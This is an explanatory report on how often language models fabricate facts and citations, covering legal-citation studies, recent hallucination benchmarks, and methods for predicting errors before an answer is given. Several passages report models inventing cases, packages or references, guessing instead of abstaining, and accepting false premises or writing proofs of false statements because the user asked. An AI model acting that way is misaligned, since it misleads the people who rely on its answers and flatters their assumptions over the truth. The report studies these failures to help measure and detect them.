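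In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 fourteen kinds of question about real American federal cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and ran more than 800,000 queries, giving the models no search tool. On the questions they could check against records, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. They counted abstentions as non-hallucinations, but the models rarely abstained.

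The models did best when asked whether a case existed. They did worse on its court, citation and author, and much worse on questions about what the opinion said, such as whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed, they were wrong about half the time, no better than random guessing.

For the most complex questions, such as a case's central holding, no database lists the right answers. So the researchers asked each question twice, with some randomness in the replies, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two replies contradicted each other. A contradiction means at least one reply is wrong, but the method misses errors when the replies agree, so it gives only a minimum hallucination rate. That minimum was 59% for the core legal question and 63% for the central holding.

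These figures do not reliably rank the questions by difficulty, because some are much easier to guess than others. Every case in the existence test was real, and the models tended to answer "yes" whatever they were asked about. The question of whether a court affirmed or reversed has only two possible answers. The citation in each prompt reveals the level of the court, which is enough to identify the Supreme Court but leaves 13 possible appeals courts or 94 possible district courts.

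Luck of this kind can't explain the whole pattern. Dahl and colleagues report that hallucinations were most common for district courts and least common for the Supreme Court across all tasks and models. When they ranked Supreme Court cases by position in the citation network, hallucinations fell sharply above roughly the 90th percentile for three of the four models, which fits the earlier findings on how often a fact appears in training. Among appeals courts, however, the models did worst on cases from the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential. A lawyer who checked a model's answer less carefully because the decision came from an important court would therefore sometimes be making a mistake.

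The results also don't measure the chance of another *Varghese*. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to find cases that supported a proposition, which left it free to invent the case itself. None of the fourteen tasks resembles that request, and all the main prompts supplied the name of a real case.

### Recall in newer models

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. The net score in the table is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The April figures come from a ranking by Artificial Analysis, and the last row comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test that the company introduced in October 2026.

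| Date of ranking | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| November 2026 (revised test) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

The revision removed questions that models had largely mastered, which lowered most models' scores. The last row is therefore not strictly comparable with the others, but the improvement over the year is too large to be an effect of the revision. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the new version, which each model answers once, without tools.

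Models reached their net scores in different ways. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but only the third-highest net score, 20. That score implies that it answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly, or 86% of those it didn't get right, compared with 81% for GPT-5 five months earlier. GPT-5.5 was far more accurate than GPT-5 but no less likely to guess when it lacked the right answer.

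By November the contrast was sharper. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *r* is its accuracy, then *r* − 0.11(1 − *r*) = 0.54, so *r* is about 59% and the share of wrong answers is about 5%. Out of a hundred questions, Fable 5.1 got about nine more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%.

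These results weaken the link between difficulty and fabrication. Obscurity still predicts that Carbon will fail to answer correctly, as it did on about four in ten of these questions, but in most of those cases it abstained or gave a partial answer. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers much more often. The difference seems to come from how the developers tuned the models, since both answered the same questions without tools.

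General ability is not a reliable guide either. In the 2025 paper, Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong scores on a broad index of intelligence had poor net scores because they guessed so much. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked below the leaders on most tests, did well.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about public figures. o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, about double the 16% for the older o1, but it was also more accurate, at 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated 48% of the time and was less accurate than o1, at 36%, so its higher hallucination rate did not come with more correct answers. Better reasoning had evidently not enabled either model to recognize when it should decline to answer.

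Web search changes these results more than anything else. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned set of 1,000 short questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, allows no tools. When the benchmark was released, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% on the original SimpleQA with web search. An estimated 3% of that test's questions are faulty, so hardly any room remains for improvement.

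### Long answers with citations

Most people don't use a chatbot just to ask short questions with one answer. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming, then had another language model play the user and ask two follow-up questions. Each prompt included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For the first three subjects, a program extracted claims from each answer and checked them against the cited documents. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. For programming, the whole reply failed if it contained an invented package, function or argument.

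The table gives hallucination rates for the strongest model from each of two developers.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

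These rates are alarming, but they don't measure how often models make false statements. A true claim fails if the model attributes it to a real paper that doesn't contain it. In one example from the paper, a model cited the right article for SimpleQA but claimed that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the article says that the answers should not change over time.

Fan and colleagues measured bad references and unsupported content separately on research questions. Without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims had a bad reference and 83.9% had content that the source didn't support. With search, these rates fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its rate of unsupported content only fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Search therefore removed most of the invented or garbled references, the failure closest to *Varghese*, but many real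 references still didn't support the models' claims. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found.

The researchers suspect that bad content outnumbers bad references because of data availability. Titles of papers and names of functions appear all over the web, while the details of an experiment or the behaviour of a function often appear only in the full source. This explanation is plausible and fits the sparse-data account, but the researchers didn't count how often any of this information occurred in the training data. Bad content verdicts are also harder to get right. On a sample of ten answers, the judging program agreed with two human judges on 87.9% of these verdicts, and the human judges agreed with each other on 92.5%.

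More thinking had mixed effects on hallucination rates. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of the time without thinking, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. For Opus 4.5, extra effort made almost no difference, and DeepSeek's thinking and non-thinking versions had nearly the same average rate. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more claims and sources, which gave them more chances to make errors.

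The 1% figure comes from LongFact, an earlier test in which models write long answers about well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues cite it to show that such tests no longer challenge the GPT-5 family, which had average rates from 54% to 85% on *HalluHard* without search. *HalluHard* has both more obscure questions and a stricter scoring rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from difficulty. OpenAI's charts suggest that topic matters even under similar scoring. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which covers seven models on two LongFact sets and a test called FActScore, the rates range from 0.8% to 37.7%. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five models on the same tests, and no rate exceeds 5.7%.

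### Recent facts and invented ones

Events after a model's training cutoff are the clearest example of a sparse region, because the training data contain nothing about them. The best-known hallucination rates are weak evidence of how models handle such events, because the large tests include few of them. AA-Omniscience deliberately favours recent facts, but fewer than 2% of its original questions concern facts that first became public in 2025. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* requires every answer to appear in Wikipedia, and *HalluHard* uses research papers and medical guidelines old enough that the models could have seen them.

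In their legal study, Dahl and colleagues found that the models hallucinated most on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and least on those from 1953 to 1969. The cause is probably thin coverage more than the training cutoff, since even a recent decision in the training data has had little time to attract commentary and citations. Either way, the result is a problem for lawyers, because the newest decisions are often the ones that matter.

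Fan and colleagues separately tested models on 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and little-cited papers and others about works the researchers had made up, using the same templates for both groups. Although the invented works were absent from the training data, the models abstained more often on them and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones.

The invented works did not produce the most fabrication, although they should have if fabrication simply increased as data became sparser. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real work has left some trace in the training data, so the model has a chance of being right and attempts an answer, while an invented work has left no consistent trace and is easier to recognise as unknown. Similarly, a familiar name apparently weakened the refusal in the Karpathy error. If this explanation is right, the risk of fabrication is greatest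 somewhere between well-known facts and complete novelty.

That is a hypothesis, and the test had only 50 questions in each category. The result can be consistent with *PhantomBench*, even though Jung and Gonen found there that models behaved similarly on rare and invented concepts. They reported a correlation, which is possible even if every model abstains less on the rare concepts. Their invented names, made from pieces of real ones, may also have seemed more familiar than a wholly invented painting.

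The wording of a question can remove this protection. Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissents that judges had never written, and asked when courts had overruled decisions that still stood. Models often accepted the premise and supplied the missing details, especially for lower courts and for the question about overruling. Llama 2 did best by a wide margin, but partly because it tended to deny that the real case or judge existed. Those denials were also hallucinations but were scored as successes, so a low error rate on false-premise questions can simply reflect a tendency to deny what the question says.

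People without lawyers are especially likely to ask difficult or novel questions. Those with no legal training may leave out a crucial fact or start from a popular misconception. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal tests measure models under the best conditions because experts have already tidied up the questions. They cite research by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in an omitted fact with an unstated assumption 41.1% of the time. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average.

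Lou and Shin suggest from this that people without lawyers may face more hallucinations as models improve. The evidence from newer models doesn't clearly support that forecast. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without, particularly on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. The effect of reasoning on abstention seems to depend on how a developer trains the model, and the sharp fall in wrong answers from some models on AA-Omniscience is consistent with this. However, none of these tests used the kind of muddled question that worries Lou and Shin.

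### Mathematics and answers that can be checked

A model can have a low error rate on questions that are both difficult and new. FrontierMath, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems written for the test. The problems in its fourth tier can take specialists a very long time and are about as hard for humans as any test problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Epoch's corrected version of that tier. That is a lower error rate than many models have on the publication details of an obscure paper.

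The problems have definite answers, however, so developers can reward a model during training whenever it answers correctly, which helps it learn methods that carry over to new problems. The model can also often check a result as it works, for example by trying a small case or calculating the same quantity another way. It has no comparable way to check a stranger's birthday, however long it thinks.

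Success falls steeply on problems that mathematicians have not solved. In the official run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The 97% failure rate doesn't distinguish false proofs presented as sound from attempts that ran out of budget or ended with a report that no proof was found. Only the false proofs would be fabrications, so on this evidence alone the fabrication rate could be anywhere from zero to 66 out of 68.

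*BrokenMath* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, tests models on problems from that year's mathematics competitions, altered so that each one asks for a proof of something false. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. This shows that a strong mathematical model will sometimes invent an argument because the user asked for one, but it doesn't give a rate for the newest models or for open problems, where nobody knows whether the statement is true.

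Models can fabricate even when their answers are easy to check. Anyone can find out whether a software package exists by trying to install it, but on *HalluHard*'s programming questions, Claude Opus 4.5 invented a package, function or argument in about a quarter of its replies, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in three-quarters. One prompt is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol for keeping groups of computers in step. If only three exist, a model can list five only by making up two. Web search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on these questions, from 32.2% to 15.8%, but Opus 4.5's rose slightly, so a model with web search won't necessarily use it well.

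Difficulty predicts fabrication fairly well when the model has to answer from memory, it has been tuned to attempt an answer anyway, and nothing checks the answer before the user sees it. Legal citations met all three conditions in 2023. Even great difficulty may predict very little when a question is hard because it takes a long chain of reasoning and the model can check each step. "Complex" and "novel" cover both kinds of question, which is one reason a warning based on those words alone would lead a careful user to check answers that are less likely to be fabricated.

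## Predicting an error before the answer is given

A warning would be more useful if it identified the particular questions a model is about to get wrong. A company could send those to a search tool or a person and let the model answer the rest. Researchers have tried to predict these errors from the training data, the text of the question, the model's internal activity before it writes anything, and the first part of its answer. Evidence that becomes available later in this process generally gives better predictions but leaves less time to act on them. Methods that use the model's internal activity also need access that users of commercial chatbots don't have.

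### What a flag is worth

Most of this research reports how well a detector ranks answers by risk (its AUROC), but users usually want to know how likely a flagged answer is to be wrong. That probability depends heavily on how often the model errs.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If a model gets 5% of 1,000 questions wrong, the detector catches 40 of the 50 errors but also flags 190 of the 950 correct answers. Only 40 of the 230 flagged answers, about 17%, are wrong. If the model gets 40% wrong, the same detector catches 320 of 400 errors and flags 120 of 600 correct answers, so about 73% of the flagged answers are wrong.

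Unflagged answers, by contrast, become less reliable as the error rate rises. At the 5% error rate, the detector passes 770 answers, and 10 of them (1.3%) are wrong. At the 40% rate, it passes 560, and 80 of them (14%) are wrong. Most flags on easy questions are therefore false alarms, but a lawyer with a hard question would have to check the unflagged citations too.

If the risk scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.88. The table repeats the calculation for weaker detectors, each at the threshold where the share of errors it misses equals the share of correct answers it flags.

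| AUROC | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right at a 5% error rate | Flags that are right at a 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 57% | 43% | 7% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 32% | 10% | 59% |
| 0.88 | 80% | 20% | 17% | 73% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 is only a little better than no detector. When 5% of all answers are wrong, 7% of the answers it flags are wrong.

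### Looking up the question in the training data

If sparse data cause errors, searching the training corpus for a question's wording might help identify questions the model is likely to get wrong. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested this on two RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers had published the training text. They built a searchable index of 1.3 trillion tokens and counted how often each question's sequences of one to five tokens occur in the corpus. They also counted key phrases that GPT-4o picked out, such as "Communist Manifesto" from a question about its authors.

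Two scores summarize the counts. The first is the average count. The second divides the count of each sequence by the count of the same sequence without its last token, then averages the logarithms of the results. This score is low when a familiar beginning has an unfamiliar continuation.

Neither score predicted errors well. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the models answered factual questions from memory, the question's wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the wording had no measurable relation to errors. The average log-probability that the model assigned to its own answer consistently predicted errors better than the counts did.

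Word-frequency counts unexpectedly showed that answers with very common wording were often hallucinated, because they tended to be stock phrases. Answers with somewhat rarer wording were more often the names of real things. This supports the suspicion that a fabricated court case could look more ordinary than a real one, because it follows a very common template.

The researchers then trained some classifiers on the log-probability alone and others on the log-probability together with the counts. Half of the answers in each set were hallucinated, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier of each kind.

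| Question set | Log-probability only | With corpus counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 75.2% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is fragile. The model sometimes wrote only "Q:", copying the prompt's format instead of answering, and the counts helped the classifier spot these outputs. They are malfunctions, but they don't state anything false. Every NQ-Open average is also a multiple of 1/165, which is consistent with five test sets of only 33 questions each. The best classifiers used counts from the answer as well as the question, so they couldn't have predicted an error before the answer was given.

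The results are weak partly because ordinary questions contain many word sequences that never occur in the corpus. Of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, 44% were missing from all 1.3 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that even an unremarkable sequence like "asked king to send him" was missing. They conclude that models have to generalize far more often than people assume, working from parts they have seen.

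A better count would measure coverage of the fact instead of the wording. But the counts that Kandpal and colleagues used require both the subject and the answer, and a forecaster doesn't know the answer, even if the corpus is published. Counts of the subject alone did not predict accuracy on the rarest facts in their study, where a warning would be most useful.

### Rating the question's difficulty

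Forecasters can judge how demanding a question is even if they can't see the training data. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes ADeLe, a system that rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. A further rating records how hard the answer would be to guess, and it is lower for a multiple-choice question than for an open one.

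GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using the written criteria. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions. For each model, they trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

The same ratings produce an ability profile for each model. An ability of 4 on a scale means the model gets about half of the questions at level 4 right. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, needs level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model answered 90.5% of that set correctly. Questions in OlymMATH Hard, a much harder set,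 need levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answered 13.3% of them correctly.

The forest's average AUROC was about 0.84 on questions from benchmarks it had trained on. It fell to 0.81 on tasks left out of training entirely and to 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. A Llama model fine-tuned to predict success directly from the text matched the forest on familiar benchmarks but did worse on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.79. It took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the forest.

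The drop on new benchmarks was larger for reasoning models. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models, according to the preprint of the same work, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The preprint attributes the drop partly to gaps between the benchmarks, which don't cover every combination of demands, and partly to a shortage of questions too hard for the best models. The shortage matters more now. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, and today's leading models would fail on fewer of these questions, leaving a forecaster with fewer failures to learn from.

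Some of the AUROC also comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of the date-arithmetic questions correctly but only 27.2% of a set of chemistry questions. A detector that could only distinguish the two kinds of question would predict GPT-4o's errors fairly well on a mixture of them. A chemist who asks only chemistry questions needs a detector that can do the harder task of predicting which of those questions the model will get wrong.

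In *HARISSA* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own device, a classifier that read only the question predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. These results suggest that the question's text is enough when the difficulty lies in the structure of the problem, as in a logic puzzle. Whether a model can answer a medical question depends more on whether it has learned a particular fact, which is very hard to tell from the wording. Fabricated citations also result from missing knowledge, so a warning based only on the question's text is likely to help least with them.

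### Reading the model before it answers

The model's internal activity should contain better evidence of what it has learned. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models to estimate "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an output that gives this estimate at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything.

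To train the new output, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness. If 20 answers were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times labeled "know" and 10 times labeled "don't know", so the output learned to give such questions a probability of about two-thirds. The table gives the AUROC for their largest model (52 billion parameters) after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of question.

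| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage from a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Trivia training transferred very well to arithmetic, perhaps because larger numbers make a sum recognisably harder. Elsewhere the AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.69. The version trained only on trivia was also poorly calibrated, giving low probabilities to nearly all the story passages, including those the model could complete. Broader training fixed this, but the model was then overconfident on the school mathematics, which it still had not trained on. A stated probability of 70% therefore can't be relied on for a new kind of question.

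P(IK) partly reflects what the model can actually answer. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question, although they had not trained the model to take documents into account. Correct hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), as did wrong hints to a lesser extent.

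P(IK) might still measure only how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. On average, each model's P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those that only the other got right. This is evidence of limited self-knowledge. In the trivia test, the models probably predicted errors mostly by recognising questions that both found hard.

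A probe can also appear to detect a model's ability when it has only picked up the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses 444 programming tasks to test whether a model's internal state before it writes a program can predict whether the program will work. Prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so the study also runs its probe after removing the part of each internal measurement that varies linearly with length. Any study that claims to find self-knowledge with a probe needs a check like this.

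#### From the name alone

One can estimate how much a model knows about a question's subject instead of judging the question itself. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models a sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon" and recorded the internal state at the last token of the name, averaged over three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They then trained a simple probe on these averages to predict the share of questions about each subject that the model would answer correctly. Their 3,472 subjects came from PopQA, with about five questions each.

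Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best version of the probe correlated at 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy on each subject, accounting for between a third and a half of the variation. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. For two of the models, Gottesman and Geva also predicted the share of correct claims in biographies the model would write, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

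Page views predicted accuracy less well than the probe, partly because a few famous pages have very high counts. When the researchers used the logarithm of page views, its correlation with the accuracy of one model's biographies rose to 0.65, almost the same as the probe's 0.66. The probe still did better in all their other comparisons. Its scores also changed in the right direction when they trained a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles about some of the subjects. Scores rose for those subjects and tended to fall for the others, although the subjects' fame had not changed.

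A developer could use such a score to decide when to run a search before the model answers. But the score is the same for every question about a subject, and a model may be able to state a scientist's field and nationality correctly but not which papers she wrote.

#### Asking the model whether it can answer

All of these probes need training examples. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tried to do without them. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, tell it to reply only "Yes" or "No", and measure the probability of "Yes" without generating a reply. Their full method, Internal Confidence, takes a weighted average of this probability across layers and tokens, giving most weight to the last layer and the last token.

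On Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the results were modest.

| Measure, taken before any answer | TriviaQA | SciQ (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the question | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Chen and colleagues report that Internal Confidence does better overall than the alternatives in their experiments and is much faster than methods that generate an answer. In these two cases, though, the extra averaging didn't improve the AUROC over the simple probability of "Yes", which scored 0.53 on school mathematics, barely above chance. Perplexity, which measures how unusual the wording is to the model, is one of the stand-ins for distance from the training data. In this small model, it predicted errors slightly worse than the model's own one-word assessment, and neither predicted them well.

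### Waiting for part of the answer

Once a model starts writing, there is more evidence for predicting an error. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that passes text through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, a probe on its internal states predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier that used only which words appeared in the prompt and those 48 tokens scored 0.641, and simpler surface features scored 0.515, close to chance.

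This would leave time to stop the model or send the question elsewhere, but the warning wouldn't be reliable. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, so assuming the same bell curves and balanced threshold as before, about one flag in five would be correct. In the paper, a fine-tuned language model reading the visible text can also do better than the word classifier, and the internal states don't beat every such model across different questions. The internal states still carried some signal when comparing two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty can't help.

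In *HARISSA*, the model's internal state predicted errors better after it had answered than before. The gap was smallest on reasoning problems, whose difficulty is visible from the start. It was larger on factual questions, which makes sense if the model's failure to recall something becomes apparent only when it tries.

Generating several answers allows another kind of check. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues had a model answer each question several times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in the same group. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of group *i*, the semantic entropy is

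−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

The entropy ranges from zero, when ten answers all mean the same, to about 2.3, when they give ten different dates. The open model that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would have scored high. Over 30 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that didn't group answers by meaning. The method needs no training examples, and users can approximate it on a commercial chatbot by asking repeatedly and comparing the answers. But it can only be applied after the model has generated the answers, and generating several takes several times as much computing as generating one.

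### Confident errors and unfamiliar subjects

Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If the model has learned a popular misconception, ten answers will agree and the semantic entropy will be low. The Karpathy error raises a similar problem for internal methods, because a probe that relies on the features for known names would probably have classified that question as safe.

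Ruscio and Thompson found that in some failures the right answer was readable inside the model. A detector that looked for stored knowledge could also have missed these failures. Strengthening the right answer fixed them 7 to 16 percentage points less often than it fixed unreadable ones that started equally far from the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson's method can't serve as a detector because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

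Asking a model to check its own answer has the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to find their own answers plausible and, without worked examples, often rated them as about 50% likely to be true. Showing a model several of its other answers to the same question improved its self-checking considerably on short factual questions and less on long ones. This is some evidence that disagreement between attempts provides information missing from a single attempt.

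The most clearly documented weakness is that a probe trained on one kind of question performs worse on another. P(IK) fell from 0.86 on trivia to around 0.65 on most other tasks, so a developer who tested it only on trivia would have badly overestimated how well it works. More varied training data helps, as the table for P(IK) shows, but nobody has collected examples of questions that are new in kind. Difficulty ratings held up better, probably because a rating for logical reasoning means roughly the same on a new benchmark as on an old one.

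### Are detectors weakest where data are sparse?

A detector can have a good overall AUROC and still fail completely on rare facts. Suppose half of all questions concern famous subjects, on which the model errs 5% of the time, and half concern obscure ones, on which it errs 40% of the time. Suppose also that the detector gives every question about an obscure subject the same high score and every question about a famous subject the same low score.

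Obscure subjects account for 89% of the model's wrong answers and 39% of its right ones. A detector could therefore predict errors by scoring questions about obscure subjects 1 and all others 0. A randomly chosen wrong answer would score higher than a randomly chosen right one 54% of the time and tie with it 41% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.75, which matches the average for difficulty ratings on new benchmarks. Among obscure questions alone, however, the detector does no better than chance because it gives them all the same score.

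A detector like this is still useful for deciding how carefully to check an answer, and it would support the sliding scale that Embry recommends to lawyers. But a lawyer who works only on obscure matters would get a warning every time and learn nothing from it.

The main AUROCs in this research pool common and rare facts, so they don't show how well the signal works on rare facts alone. Two results suggest that it may be weaker there. The question's text was almost useless as a predictor on medical exams, where success depends on particular facts. The log-probability of the answer also worked less well on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA. Zhang and colleagues describe NQ-Open as the harder set, but the tiny test sets and the stray "Q:" outputs weaken that comparison.

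Errors may be hardest to predict on half-known subjects, such as obscure real works. Fan and colleagues' models abstained less often on these than on invented works. A detector that relies on unfamiliarity might then do reasonably well on familiar and unknown subjects but badly on half-known ones. To test this, researchers could take a model with a published training corpus, sort questions by how many documents cover the answer, and report AUROC within each group. They would need many questions per group, because a group in which the model is nearly always wrong contains few right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

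### Rates, questions and places in the text

Forecasts of overall error rates are the most successful. Calibration matters more than AUROC here, because prediction errors on individual questions can cancel out. Zhou and colleagues report that success rates predicted from the difficulty ratings differed from actual rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar benchmarks, 2 points on new tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A company could rate a sample of the questions it expects from customers and average the predicted chances of failure to get a usable estimate of the error rate before any customer asks a question. The singleton rate, by contrast, gives only a minimum and requires the training corpus.

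The ratings predict success, so an abstention counts as a failure just as a fabrication does, and a cautious model's predicted failure rate could be far above its hallucination rate. A gap of 4 points is also large for a model that rarely fails. The gap is an average over several benchmarks, so it could be wider for any one new kind of question.

Error predictions for individual questions are good enough to help decide which answers to check, but not to replace checking. Before the model answers, a trained probe can predict errors with an AUROC above 0.85 on the kind of question it was trained on. On new kinds, 0.6 to 0.75 is more typical, and if the model's error rate is low, most flags would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a quick automatic search, but less so if each flag takes an hour of a lawyer's time or if users come to treat unflagged answers as verified.

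Methods that work before an answer begins cannot predict where in it a fabrication will appear. The closest alternative is to detect fabrications as the text is generated. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had a language model with web search mark which names, dates and citations in long answers were fabricated. They trained probes on these labels to give every token a risk score during generation. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They also detected wrong answers in mathematics, although their training labels covered only invented items such as names and dates.

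A developer could use such a probe to interrupt an answer at the name of a doubtful case and look the case up before the user sees it. For a failure like *Varghese*, that would be more valuable than a general warning about novel questions. But the probe detects a fabrication only once it has begun. It doesn't calculate the step in advance, which Restrepo and colleagues claim to do with n*, and it doesn't support their formula. The probe that read 48 tokens of reasoning did warn in advance that the eventual answer was likely to be wrong, but it didn't indicate where the reasoning would fail.

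## What foreseeability asks of designers, users and courts

Engineers often have to manage failures they can predict only as a rate. A company that makes smoke alarms may know that about one in a thousand will be faulty without knowing which ones. It can still work out how much harm a faulty alarm would do and how likely a test is to catch it, then decide what to change.

Failure mode and effects analysis is a widely used version of this. Engineers list each way a product can fail and score it from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores and work on the failures with the highest results first. The scores are ranks, so the result gives only a rough order of priority, and actual probabilities are better when they are available.

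### A legal assistant and an unsettled question

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool to argue that bankruptcy pauses a treaty's time limit, and it drafts a brief with 20 citations. Assume 2% of its citations are to invented cases and 10% are to real cases that don't support the point. Assume also that looking up the citations exposes 99% of the invented cases, and that reading the real cases exposes 90% of those that don't support the point. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains in the brief is as follows.

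| Check | An invented case remains | An unsupported claim remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 88% |
| Look up every case | 0.4% | 88% |
| Look up and read every case | 0.4% | 18% |

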